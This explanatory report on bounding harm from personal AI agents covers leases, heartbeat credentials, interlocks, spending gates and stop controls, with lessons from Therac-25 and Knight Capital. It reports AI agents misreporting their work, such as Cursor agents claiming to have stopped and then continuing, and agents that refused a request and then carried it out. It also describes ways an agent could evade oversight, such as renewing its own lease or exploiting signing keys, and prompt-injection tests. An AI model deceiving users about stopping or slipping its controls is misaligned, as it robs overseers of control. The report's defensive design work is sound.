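With 10 minutes left, an agent that deletes one message a second can delete 600 more, while one that deletes one a minute can delete 10. The table leaves out in-flight actions:

| Time left on the lease | One deletion a minute | One deletion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 | 600 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 3,600 |
| 8 hours | 480 | 28,800 |

Renewing early makes the remaining time more predictable. An agent that renews a 10-minute lease every 5 minutes has between 5 and 10 minutes left whenever contact fails.

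The bound limits the number of actions, not the harm each one can do, so a single bank transfer could do more harm than 600 deletions. It also holds only if the gate checks each action. If the gate checks a command once and the command then deletes 2,000 messages in a loop, all 2,000 deletions count as in flight. Zhu and Wang warn that a service may accept work and later complete it without checking the permission again, and that work would also count as in flight.

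The OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that time limits work poorly for fast agents and suggests limiting the number of operations instead. If a lease also caps deletions at 50, the agent in the example can delete 50 more messages instead of 600, plus any in flight. A rate limit would also help by reducing *r*.

### The user is supposed to be asleep

A train driver should always be at the controls, so silence from the driver is a sign of trouble. A personal agent's user may be silent for eight hours because they are asleep, and the agent is often most useful then. Renewing a 10-minute lease throughout those eight hours would require 48 responses from the user. An eight-hour lease would let them sleep, but an agent deleting one file a second could delete 28,800 files before the lease expired.

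Renewal could depend on something other than the user's presence:

| What renewal depends on | Does it work overnight? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user's presence | Only with a very long lease | Harm the user approves without looking |
| An independent monitor's approval | Yes | Harm the monitor doesn't recognise |
| A working control channel | Yes | Any harm that occurs while the channel works |
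| A new grant for each task | Yes, for tasks approved beforehand | Harm within an approved task |

**The user's presence** suits actions that the user would want to supervise anyway, such as a large inbox clean-up. The gate could allow deletions only while the user is following the work, but let the agent read mail and write drafts at any time.

**An independent monitor** can renew a short lease all night. If it crashes or loses contact, the lease runs out and the agent's authority ends. The monitor needs some evidence that the agent is still behaving properly. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes credentials that depend partly on attestation, a signed proof of which software is running. If a later attestation fails, the agent loses its credential. This could catch an altered program but not an agent following instructions hidden in an email, because its software hasn't changed. Catching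 that would require a monitor that examines the agent's actions, and such monitors still miss some dangerous actions.

**A working control channel** shows that the user could stop the agent, even if nobody is watching it. A control server could regularly exchange test messages with the gate and renew the lease only if they get through. The test shouldn't include the user's phone, which may be switched off at night.

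**A new grant for each task** ties the agent's authority to something the user requested. In *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*, Yakung (2026) proposes a short-lived token that contains a fingerprint of the user's original instruction. If the agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's token must expire no later than the original. The fingerprint identifies the instruction but doesn't show that the agent is still following it. Surapani and colleagues list task completion among the events that should end an agent's access, along with changes to its model or instructions. But a standing job such as "tidy my inbox every half hour" never finishes, so its grant needs an end date.

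User approval and automatic lease renewal work best together. The user could approve an inbox job for a week, and a monitor could renew a 10-minute lease during each run as long as the control channel works. A forgotten job would then lose its authority within a week of the last approval, or within 10 minutes if the control channel failed during a run.

### Heartbeat-bound credentials

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a lease for sub-agents that depends on heartbeats from the main agent:

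1. Every 10 seconds, the main agent's software signs a heartbeat containing the current time period and sends it to the sub-agents.
2. A sub-agent attaches its latest heartbeat to each request it makes to a service.
3. The service checks the signatures and the heartbeat's age, using a stored public key and its own clock.
4. If the heartbeat is too old, the service refuses the request.

When someone shuts down the main agent, the heartbeats stop and the sub-agents soon lose access. No stop message has to reach them, and the service doesn't have to contact a central server. With the recommended settings, a heartbeat remains valid for the 10-second period in which it was made and the next three. If the main agent stops just after signing a heartbeat at the start of a period, its sub-agents can keep working for up to 40 seconds.

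Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds with these settings. With heartbeats every 2 seconds, the delay was 7.8 seconds, within the 8-second limit. In a stress test with three levels of agents, the lowest agent was cut off after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit.

Another test used five sub-agents running GPT-4o mini, with settings that allowed at most 20 seconds of further access. After the main agent was killed, the sub-agents made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds that Deochake recorded. The rate was about four calls a second in both cases, so the lease reduced the harm by shortening the time the sub-agents could keep acting, as the bound predicts. At that rate, a full hour would have allowed about 14,000 calls.

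Deochake calls the 40-second limit a 90-fold improvement on OAuth, but this assumes that nobody revokes the one-hour token or that the revocation doesn't reach the service. The advantage is therefore greatest when the network has failed or the service doesn't check tokens online.

Heartbeats also don't show that the main agent is behaving well. If a simple timer signs them, they can continue while the agent deletes the wrong mail, much as the pedal at Waterfall stayed down after the driver collapsed. Deochake relies on a separate monitor or a person to notice a problem and shut the agent down.

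### What expiry costs

A lease can end even when nothing is wrong with the agent. If its monitor crashes at 1 a.m., the agent may miss a 6 a.m. flight check-in. The lease may also run out halfway through a job, such as after the agent has cancelled one plane ticket but before it has bought its replacement. Before the agent starts steps that belong together, the framework should check that the lease has enough time left for all of them, and renew it if necessary.

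Network faults cause similar interruptions. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents that lost 10% of their heartbeats at random. Services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests when they accepted heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, and 1.11% when the limit was 10 seconds. Real losses often come in bursts. If a home computer sends the heartbeats to an agent in the cloud, a two-minute router restart would lock the agent out for more than a minute. Sending some heartbeats in advance would avoid this, but they would stay valid for a while after the user shut the sender down.

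Expiry also depends on accurate clocks. If a service's clock runs behind, old heartbeats look newer than they are. In Deochake's tests, a clock 30 seconds behind extended the longest delay from 40 to 70 seconds. A clock that is far enough ahead makes even new heartbeats look too old, so the service refuses an agent that should have access. That error is usually safer, but the user still loses work.

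People may also renew a lease out of habit. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people who approved one prompt after another let most of the planted dangerous commands through. A user who gets dozens of renewal requests a day might tap "yes" without reading them or write a script to do it. Sending fewer requests and counting some of the user's normal work as renewal would help. For example, reviewing the agent's proposed deletions could renew its permission to delete, but unlocking the phone should not.

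### An agent that renews its own lease

A lease doesn't limit an agent that can renew it without permission. An agent with access to the user's mailbox can open a renewal link sent by email, and one that controls the browser can click a renewal button on a website where the user is signed in. An agent that can run any command on its owner's computer may also be able to restart the program that sends the heartbeats.

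In Deochake's design, someone who steals the key that signs heartbeats can keep producing valid heartbeats until every service stops accepting that key. Deochake therefore assumes that the key is in secure hardware. *Agent Authenticator* also keeps keys in hardware, and it revokes a credential if a counter fails to increase, which suggests that someone has copied the key. Secure hardware makes a key difficult to copy, but an agent can use the key without copying it if the hardware signs whatever the agent requests.

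*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses a similar problem with agents that produce new versions of themselves. An agent might present approvals from several differently named certifiers that it controls. The paper's design rejects these approvals and keeps the record of the agent's authority outside the agent's reach. Restoring an older version of the agent doesn't restore authority it has already used.

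The same rules would work for leases. Approval from a sub-agent or a script the agent started shouldn't count as renewal. The gate should store the expiry time and the number of operations left. If the user has to renew the lease, the gate could require a fingerprint on a phone the agent can't control. A monitor that renews it overnight should run under a separate account, with a key the agent can't read or use.

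## Can interlocks and hard limits prevent harm before anyone intervenes?

A lease limits how long an agent can act, but the agent can make a bad payment in a moment. An interlock makes an action impossible until a stated condition holds, so it can block that payment even if no monitor has noticed a problem and the user is asleep.

### Interlocks on railways, machines and chemical plants

At a railway junction, movable rails called points direct each train onto one track or another. In a traditional signal box, the signaller sets points and signals with levers, and metal bars between the levers block dangerous combinations. The lever that lets a train proceed won't move until the points are in position and the signals for conflicting routes are at stop. Once pulled, it locks those other levers in place. Even a tired signaller therefore can't clear two trains for conflicting routes, though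 they can still delay a train.

Opening the guard on a factory saw trips a switch that cuts power to the motor. If the blade takes several seconds to stop, a lock also keeps the guard shut until the blade is still.

A chemical plant usually has two separate systems. The ordinary controller adjusts temperatures and flows to keep production running. The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it shuts down, or "trips", the process when a measurement crosses a limit. If a broken sensor gives the ordinary controller a wrong reading, the safety system can still act on the reading from its own sensor.

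*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) keeps this separation when adding a language model to a plant. The model proposes how to recover from a fault, and a separate program checks each proposal before it is carried out. After a fixed number of rejections, control passes to a fallback that engineers designed in advance. The plant's interlocks and safety system stay in place, and the model has no authority over them.

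### When software replaced the interlocks

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that the machine's predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL relied more on software for protection in the Therac-25 and did not duplicate all the hardware safeguards.

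The software's tasks shared data without proper coordination, so the result could depend on their timing. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out software errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without giving a reason. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a possible overdose, AECL replied in February 1986 that an overdose was impossible. Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in the next two months.

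Engineers later found related faults in the Therac-20's software. Nobody had recognised them earlier because the hardware interlocks had prevented injuries. An interlock can hide a fault as well as contain it, so it should record every action it blocks.

AECL's fixes included a hardware circuit that detected unsafe radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse. The circuit didn't have to identify the software error, so it also protected patients from errors nobody had found. For a personal agent, an instruction such as "never spend more than $100" resembles a software check, because the model that makes the mistake also has to apply the rule. A payment card with $100 on it is closer to the circuit, because it limits spending even if the model fails to apply the rule.

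A backup is only as independent as the parts it relies on. In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

An interlock usually blocks one kind of action, but some machines need a continuous response. The Simplex architecture provides one by pairing two controllers. Crenshaw (2008) credits the idea to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". The complex controller performs better, but nobody can prove that it is safe. The simple controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it. A switching rule decides which one is in charge:

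```
for each command from the complex controller:
    predict the state that the command would lead to
    if the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from there:
        carry out the command
    otherwise:
        reject it and let the simple controller take over
```

The safe region is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the car is 70 metres from the wall and the complex controller commands it to hold its speed for another second, 50 metres will remain, so the rule allows the command. Holding the speed for a second more would leave only 30 metres, so the rule rejects that command and the car brakes to a halt 10 metres from the wall.

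*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a rule that allows a command, even an unwise one, unless it might make the machine unstable. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has sophisticated control software and a simpler backup based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The main software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

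The size of the safe region determines how often the simple controller takes over. If engineers make the region too small, the rule rejects harmless commands, as Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Shielding is a gentler option. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a shield rejects or changes single actions and leaves the complex controller in charge. Most limits on a personal agent work this way, since the agent can continue its job after a refusal.

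If the safety argument depends only on the gate, developers can replace the model without redoing the argument. This matters for personal agents, whose vendors change models every few months. However, *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that one common way of certifying such gates makes the argument depend on the model too.

### A safe region for an email or payment account

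For a personal agent, the simple controller could be a short program that sends nothing, cancels refundable bookings and alerts the user. An account is in its safe region if this program could still prevent serious loss.

In a mailbox, the region could include every state where all changes are reversible and nothing has been sent without approval. Archiving a newsletter keeps the mailbox in the region, and so does moving it to the trash, as long as someone checks the trash before the provider empties it. Permanent deletion takes the mailbox out of the region unless there is a backup. Emailing a stranger does too, because the simple program can't recall the message.

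For a payment account, the region could have two boundaries:

```
spent this week + pending + new payment <= weekly cap
balance - pending - new payment >= bills due before payday
```

Suppose the balance is $1,500, bills of $1,100 are due and the agent has $200 in pending payments. That leaves $200 for a new payment. If the agent has also spent $50 of a $300 weekly cap, and pending payments count toward the cap, only $50 remains under it. The lower limit applies, so the agent can make a new payment of up to $50.

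The region can also cover the order of steps. In the flight change described earlier, the user had no ticket between the cancellation and the new purchase, and a program that can only stop actions could not have fixed that. A gate that blocks the cancellation until the airline has confirmed the replacement ticket would keep the trip inside the region throughout.

A car's stopping distance follows from physics, but the boundaries of an account depend on how much loss the user will accept and on other people's rules, such as a shop's refund policy. These boundaries also cover only what the gate can measure. An insulting email to the user's employer costs nothing and deletes nothing, but it may do more harm than a $300 purchase.

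### Limits that an agent's gate can enforce

Developers can build several kinds of limit into a gate outside the agent framework, such as Khan's SoundGate, or into the accounts themselves.

| Limit | What it checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed tools | Whether the job needs this tool | Harmful use of a permitted tool |
| Allowed recipients | The address or payee | The wrong attachment to the right person |
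| Spending cap | The amount and the running total | An unwanted purchase below the cap |
| Rate limit | The number of actions per hour or day | Slow, steady damage |
| Required backup | Whether a restorable copy exists | A mistake that nobody notices before the copy expires |
| Circuit breaker | Unusual totals, errors or refusals | Whatever happens before it trips |
| Separate account | Nothing, but it limits what is within reach | The loss of everything in that account |

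**Lists of allowed tools and recipients** are the simplest limits because the gate only has to check names against them. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in a safety-critical setting. One tool can only read measurements, another can only run simulations, and any tool that changes the equipment accepts only reversible adjustments below a cap. Similarly, a personal agent's calendar tool could move events but not delete them.

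**Caps and rate limits** need to cover the total as well as each action. With a cap of $50 per payment and no cap on the total, an agent could make 20 payments of $49 and spend $980. The gate also has to count across runs and sub-agents. If the count restarts at each half-hourly wake-up, a limit of 10 emails per run allows 480 a day.

**A required backup** is useful only if the gate checks it. An agent may report that it has made a copy when it hasn't, so the gate should confirm that the copy exists and is complete, and that the agent can't delete it.

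**A circuit breaker** blocks all actions of one kind once their count exceeds a threshold, until someone resets it. If an inbox job normally deletes about 20 messages, a breaker could trip at 50. Such a breaker, if it counted messages and not commands, would probably have prevented most of the damage to Yue's inbox, where the agent reported "hundreds" of messages.

**A separate account** still limits the damage if the gate fails. A prepaid card with $100 on it can't lose $5,000, and an agent with only its own email account can't delete the user's mail. This setup is less convenient, because the agent can't tidy the user's mailbox either.

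### Knight Capital

The closest precedent for an agent that acts wrongly on real accounts comes from the stock market. On August 1, 2012, software at Knight Capital, an American broker, lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. It had valid access to the exchanges, and nobody had attacked it. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the cause. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), it developed over nine years:

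1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on its servers.
2. In 2005, it moved the counter that told Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function.
3. In July 2012, it installed new software that reused Power Peg's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
4. On August 1, customer orders turned on Power Peg on that server. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the exchanges.

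The software turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were complete but had no connection to the part that was sending them.

Knight had warnings and limits, but none of them could stop an order. Its computers sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit that nothing enforced automatically. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times that limit. The main monitoring screen didn't display the limits, so whoever watched it had to remember them, and the heavy trading made the screen's figures late and inaccurate.

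Knight's staff then made the failure worse. They looked for the fault while the system was still trading and losing an average of about $10 million a minute. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which turned on Power Peg there too. Knight had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight had also missed an earlier chance to look for such weaknesses. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used test data for real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but didn't consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. A user makes the same mistake if their agent sends an unwanted email and they block only that recipient.

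### Checks before every trade

The United States already had a rule against this. The SEC adopted it in 2010, and Knight was the first firm to face enforcement action under it. In announcing the settlement, the SEC (2013) said that Knight would pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) sets out what brokers with direct access to an exchange must reject before an order goes out. Each requirement has a plausible equivalent for a personal agent's payments:

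| A broker must reject | A payment gate could reject |
|---|---|
| Orders that take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit | Payments that take the agent over its weekly cap |
| Orders outside set limits on price or size, singly or over a short period | Any payment above $100, or a sixth payment within an hour |
| Orders that appear to be duplicates | A second payment for the same item |
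| Orders for securities the customer may not trade | Payments to kinds of business the user has excluded |

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a customer can't raise its own limit during the day. Likewise, an agent shouldn't be able to raise its own cap. The staff also say that the checks must be automatic if any electronic system helps carry out the trade, and that a broker with separate checks must coordinate them. Without similar coordination, a personal agent with a $300 cap on a bank card and another $300 cap on an online wallet can spend $600.

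The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left its software with those that had entered it. That comparison would suit agents well, because it doesn't require judging whether a purchase is wise. If the user asked for one dishwasher, the gate can block an order for a second.

The Knight case shows that a limit has to be built into the path orders take to the exchange. The firm had a limit on file and people watching a screen, but orders could go out without being checked by either. An agent's spending cap has the same weakness if it exists only in the agent's instructions or on a dashboard.

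### Refusing by default

Designers have to decide what happens when a gate itself crashes or loses its data. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, September 2026) describes a gate for robots that take instructions from a language model. The gate fails closed, which means it refuses any action it can't check. Designers of an agent with a bank card face the same choice.

In AuthGuard-R, the user confirms and digitally signs a mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, places, limits and expiry time. The model can propose anything, but an authorisation gate written in ordinary code compares each proposal with the mission. A second gate checks physical safety. In one example, a hospital robot has to take medicine to Station 101 and sees a notice telling it to deliver everything to Station 103. The route to 103 is safe, so a safety check would allow it. The authorisation gate blocks it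 because text seen by a camera can't change a destination that the user has signed.

Refusing everything could leave a robot stranded or holding something dangerous. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore allow a small set of emergency actions that the user has authorised beforehand, under their own narrow conditions. The robot may stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. If the gate crashes, the model's commands must never get through unchecked.

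A personal agent's emergency actions could include stopping the run, cancelling a refundable booking and alerting the user. The alert should have fixed wording and go to a fixed address. If the model could write it freely, an attacker might use the emergency channel to send out private data.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with two models and 240 attempts to change the mission through text from cameras, microphones and other untrusted sources. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the false instructions in about 19% of its trials and Qwen2.5 7B in about 72%. The gate rejected all 109 unauthorised actions that resulted. In a separate test with hand-written actions, a physical-safety check alone let through all 11 unauthorised ones, which the researchers had chosen to be physically safe. The check and the gate together blocked all 11 and allowed all seven legitimate actions.

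The evidence that the gate blocks attacks is stronger than the evidence that it allows legitimate actions. Even if the seven legitimate actions tested were a random sample, the true rate of wrongful refusals could be as high as 35%. One of the six kinds of attack the researchers tried never produced an unauthorised action, so the 109 rejections come from repeated versions of the other five, in tests without a working robot.

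In one failure during development, the gate let the robot return to base at the wrong time. The robot was supposed to return only when its battery was low, but nobody had put that condition into the mission. When the researchers added the condition and repeated the action, the gate blocked it.

Yu and colleagues, who found agents that refused a request and then carried it out, propose an interceptor modelled on Simplex. It compares what the agent says with what it does, tracks repeated actions and can force the run to end. On recorded runs, it would have caught the violations they had observed without stopping the harmless task. But they had already studied those failures, and the test included only one harmless task. In a live run, an interceptor would also change what the agent does next.

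An agent's next step after a refusal depends partly on the information the gate returns. Vyas and colleagues recommend giving a specific reason, such as which limit the proposal broke and by how much, because the model then finds an acceptable proposal sooner. The same detail can help a hijacked agent evade the limits. A gate could return the full reason for refusing a calendar change, but return only "refused" and alert the user when an agent repeatedly tries to pay a stranger.

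Another risk is that people may bypass limits that block too much. Drivers on Sydney's trains wedged the dead-man pedal to avoid holding it down, and a user whose agent stops at every second email may switch the limits off.

### Turning a hazard into a rule

The missing battery condition is a typical failure. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents have come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and overlooked conditions, rather than coding errors like those in the Therac-25. An interlock enforces only the conditions written into it, so it gives no protection when the necessary condition was left out.

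For many emails, it is hard to see what that condition would be. Sha gives the easy case of a program that sorts a list. A second program can quickly check that the result is in order and that no item has changed, and use a slower, proven method if the check fails. There is usually no such exact test for whether an email should be sent, since the same message may be kind to one person and hurtful to another. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which concerns agents that change cloud computing systems, similarly argues that a gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but that judging whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic.

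Some of these vague rules do contain a precise one. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) look for such precise rules with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields. STPA examines how parts that each work correctly can cause harm together. In their example, a user asks an agent to resolve calendar conflicts, then adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. Although every tool works as intended, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

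The analysis gets from this hazard to an enforceable rule in steps:

| Step | In the calendar example |
|---|---|
| Who could suffer a loss? | The user and the other people at the meeting |
| What do they value? | Privacy for the user, prompt notice for the others |
| What would the loss be? | Colleagues learn private information, or hear of the change too late |
| What could the agent do to cause it? | Put details of one event into an email about another |
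| What should it do instead? | Include only the essential details of the meeting |
| What can a gate check? | No email contains data marked as private from its recipient |

The gate can enforce the last rule without understanding the email, by checking the recipient against labels on the data. Each label lists who may see a piece of data, and anything derived from private data inherits its restriction. Tools would have to supply these labels, which the Model Context Protocol doesn't currently require.

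Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four groups. The gate blocks some flows of data outright, such as private details going into an email. It requires others, such as a notice to every attendee after a meeting moves. It allows routine flows and asks the user about uncertain ones. Rules from different groups can conflict. If the agent has read the whole calendar, a strict privacy rule may block the notice that another rule requires. A fixed template that contains only the meeting's old and new times would satisfy both.

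To check the rules, the researchers described the calendar agent in Alloy, a tool that searches all possible sequences of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found ways for private data to leak. With them, it found none, and the agent could still move a meeting and tell the attendees. Because this is a proof about a simplified description rather than a test of a running agent, it doesn't measure how often the rules would prevent harm or block work. It also assumes that the labels are right, so if a tool labels the medical appointment "public", the gate will let it through.

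*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) objects more broadly that designers can't list every possible failure of a language-model agent in advance, because the possibilities are open-ended. Hazard analysis partly avoids this problem by starting from losses, which are fewer than the ways to cause them. For example, a rule against sending private data to outsiders applies whether the agent is careless, hijacked or faulty in a way nobody has thought of. However, hazard analysis covers only the losses that someone considered.

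Doshi and colleagues chose an agent with one job because they think it is hard to state precise requirements for a general-purpose agent. Personal agents are general-purpose, but many of their jobs are narrow, so the framework could load a different set of limits for each job. For example, the calendar job could email attendees from a template, while the inbox job couldn't send anything. Ordinary code should choose the set based on the schedule or the user's request, because an agent that chose its own limits could choose the loosest.

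## Will a person notice and press stop in time?

Limits block only the harm that someone foresaw. When an agent goes wrong in another way, a person has to notice, decide to intervene and find a control that works. People can fail to do this even with a marked button beside them.

### Twenty minutes beside a stop button

Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and nobody pressed the stop button. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

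The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case isn't enough to tell whether the campaign helped, but an agent's user can prepare in a similar way by trying the stop control on a harmless job before needing it.

The user has a harder task than those riders did. The danger on the escalator was easy to see, but an inbox still looks tidy after an agent archives the wrong invoice. A station also has staff and passers-by who might notice a problem, while most personal agents have only one user, who may not be looking.

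### The rules for an emergency stop

ISO's *Emergency stop function* (2015), usually called ISO 13850, is the international standard for emergency stops on machinery. It requires that a single human action trigger the stop. The control must work at all times and override everything else the machine is doing, without interfering with other protection such as the release of trapped people. The machine must then stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the control, and the reset must not restart it.

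People also have to be able to find and reach the control. The button is red on a yellow background so that they can find it. IDEC, which makes emergency stop switches, quotes the rule that "the operator and others who could need to actuate them" must have direct access. A hand-operated button should be 0.6 to 1.7 metres above the floor. IDEC adds that someone must inspect the machine to find out why it stopped before anyone releases the button.

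Designers must build a factory stop button so that nobody has to think through the consequences before pressing it, which lets workers press it whenever they are in doubt. An AI agent's user often does have to think first, because stopping halfway through a flight change may leave them without a ticket.

For *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall interviewed researchers who see a similar difficulty with shutting down large AI systems. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, says people would have to decide when a shutdown is justified, perhaps before they have all the information. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation adds that a shutdown has downsides, which discourage people from using it. Developers of personal agents can reduce both problems by choosing a safe state for each job in advance, so that pressing stop rarely makes things worse.

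None of these rules helps a person notice the danger. A diagram in the standard's first edition (ISO, 1996) starts its timeline when someone becomes aware that a stop is necessary. ISO also doesn't allow the emergency stop to replace other safeguards.

### How agents' stop controls compare

ISO 13850 doesn't cover software agents, but its rules are a useful test for them. Neither Gemini Spark nor OpenClaw's stop command passes:

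| Rule | Gemini Spark | OpenClaw's stop command |
|---|---|---|
| One action starts the stop | One click cancels one task; turning Spark off takes several | One recognised phrase ends one run |
| The control always works | Not if the user is offline | Not if the framework has hung |
| The stop overrides everything | If the user stops the browser, Gemini may continue another way | Background commands may keep running |
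| The stop lasts until a reset | Yes, if the user turns Spark off | No, the next scheduled wake-up can start a new run |
| A reset doesn't restart the work | Turning Spark back on resumes paused tasks and schedules | The stop doesn't last, so there is nothing to reset |
| Other people can reach the control | Only with access to the user's account | Only if they can message the agent or use its computer |

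The closest thing to an emergency stop in Spark is the setting that turns it off. Google says this pauses all tasks and schedules and deletes the data saved in the remote browser, including sign-in cookies. But the setting is inside a menu, and Google's instructions cover only the web and Mac apps, although Spark also works in the phone app. When the user turns Spark back on, it may resume the task they wanted to stop, so it is safer to cancel that task and delete its schedule as well.

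A Spark user can have up to 50 active schedules and 15 tasks running at once, according to Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*. Someone who can't tell which task is causing trouble may have to open several to find it, or turn everything off.

Google gives conflicting information about what happens to Spark when the user's device is off. According to its main help page, schedules won't run, but according to its page about schedules, Spark runs in the cloud and keeps working. Switching off a laptop or phone therefore may not stop it. If the user cancels the subscription, tasks already in progress will still finish.

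ChatGPT lists its scheduled tasks on one page, where users can pause or delete each task and see when it will next run, according to *ChatGPT Pulse Is Dying As Scheduled Tasks Become The New Hub*. The page makes future runs easier to prevent, but users may still need another control to stop a run that has started.

Some stop buttons depend on the agent's own software. In the workplace chat service Slack, clicking the stop button sends a notice to the agent's software, which "should" then stop work and confirm this to the user, according to Slack's *agent_session_stopped event*. If the developer hasn't set the software up to receive the notice, the user sees only a loading indicator that does nothing when clicked.

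An agent can keep working even after it confirms that it has stopped. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that an agent wrote "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and immediately started a new task. In *I can't find a way to stop agents in Cursor web*, a user reported being unable to find a stop control or delete the agent while it was working. These are single complaints and don't show how common either problem is.

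The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 agents as of December 31, 2025, according to its *Further Details*. Its researchers read public documents and did not test the products. They found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four others had no documented way despite acting without supervision: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, users could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The index predates Muse and dots, and one product it examined closely, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, is no longer available.

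### How much an agent can do before a person responds

Suppose an agent starts sending unwanted emails, one every 10 seconds. The number that go out depends on the user's whole response time:

```
emails sent = emails per second
              x (seconds to notice + understand + reach the control
                 + seconds for the stop to take effect)
```

A user who is watching the agent might take 20 seconds to notice a problem and press stop. One who gets a phone notification while cooking might take two minutes to look at it, 30 seconds to understand it and 30 seconds to find the stop button. A sleeping user might not respond for eight hours.

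Two safeguards can reduce the damage: a 10-minute hold on outgoing mail, as in the delayed sending described earlier, and a limit of 20 emails an hour. With these assumed response times, the following numbers of emails go out:

| User | Response time | No safeguard | 10-minute hold | Limit of 20 an hour | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | 20 seconds | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Phone nearby | 3 minutes | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
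| Asleep | 8 hours | 2,880 | 2,820 | 160 | 160 |

The hold protects a user who responds quickly but makes almost no difference overnight. The limit does nothing in the first three minutes, because the agent hasn't reached it yet, but it prevents most of the overnight damage. The two therefore work well together, though 160 unwanted emails could still do a lot of harm. Holding routine overnight mail until the user checks it in the morning would prevent that too, but would delay it longer.

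The user has the full 10 minutes to respond if the framework notifies them when the hold begins. If it instead sends only a summary at the end of the run, some or all of the emails may already have gone out.

Many runs are too short for anyone to interrupt. In a February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. A turn is the work the agent does before handing control back to the user. The user with the phone would miss the whole of such a turn.

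An agent running a script can act even faster. If it deletes 10 messages a second, it can delete 200 in the 20 seconds that even a watching user may take to stop it. Having the agent move messages to the trash lets the user recover them, whereas a hold on outgoing mail doesn't protect against deletions.

### Watching a machine that usually works

People are poor at watching for rare failures. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited evidence that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to supervise the automation and take over when it fails.

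Bainbridge also pointed out that people lose skills they no longer use, although taking over from a failing machine may require more skill than usual. Similarly, someone whose agent has handled their mail for six months may no longer know which suppliers they normally pay, so they may struggle to spot a false invoice in the few seconds they spend on an approval request.

Alarms can draw a person's attention to a problem, but too many of them draw attention away from it. EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to industrial alarm systems, lists an average of one alarm every 10 minutes as acceptable for an operator during normal running and more than one a minute as unacceptable. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in about 11 minutes.

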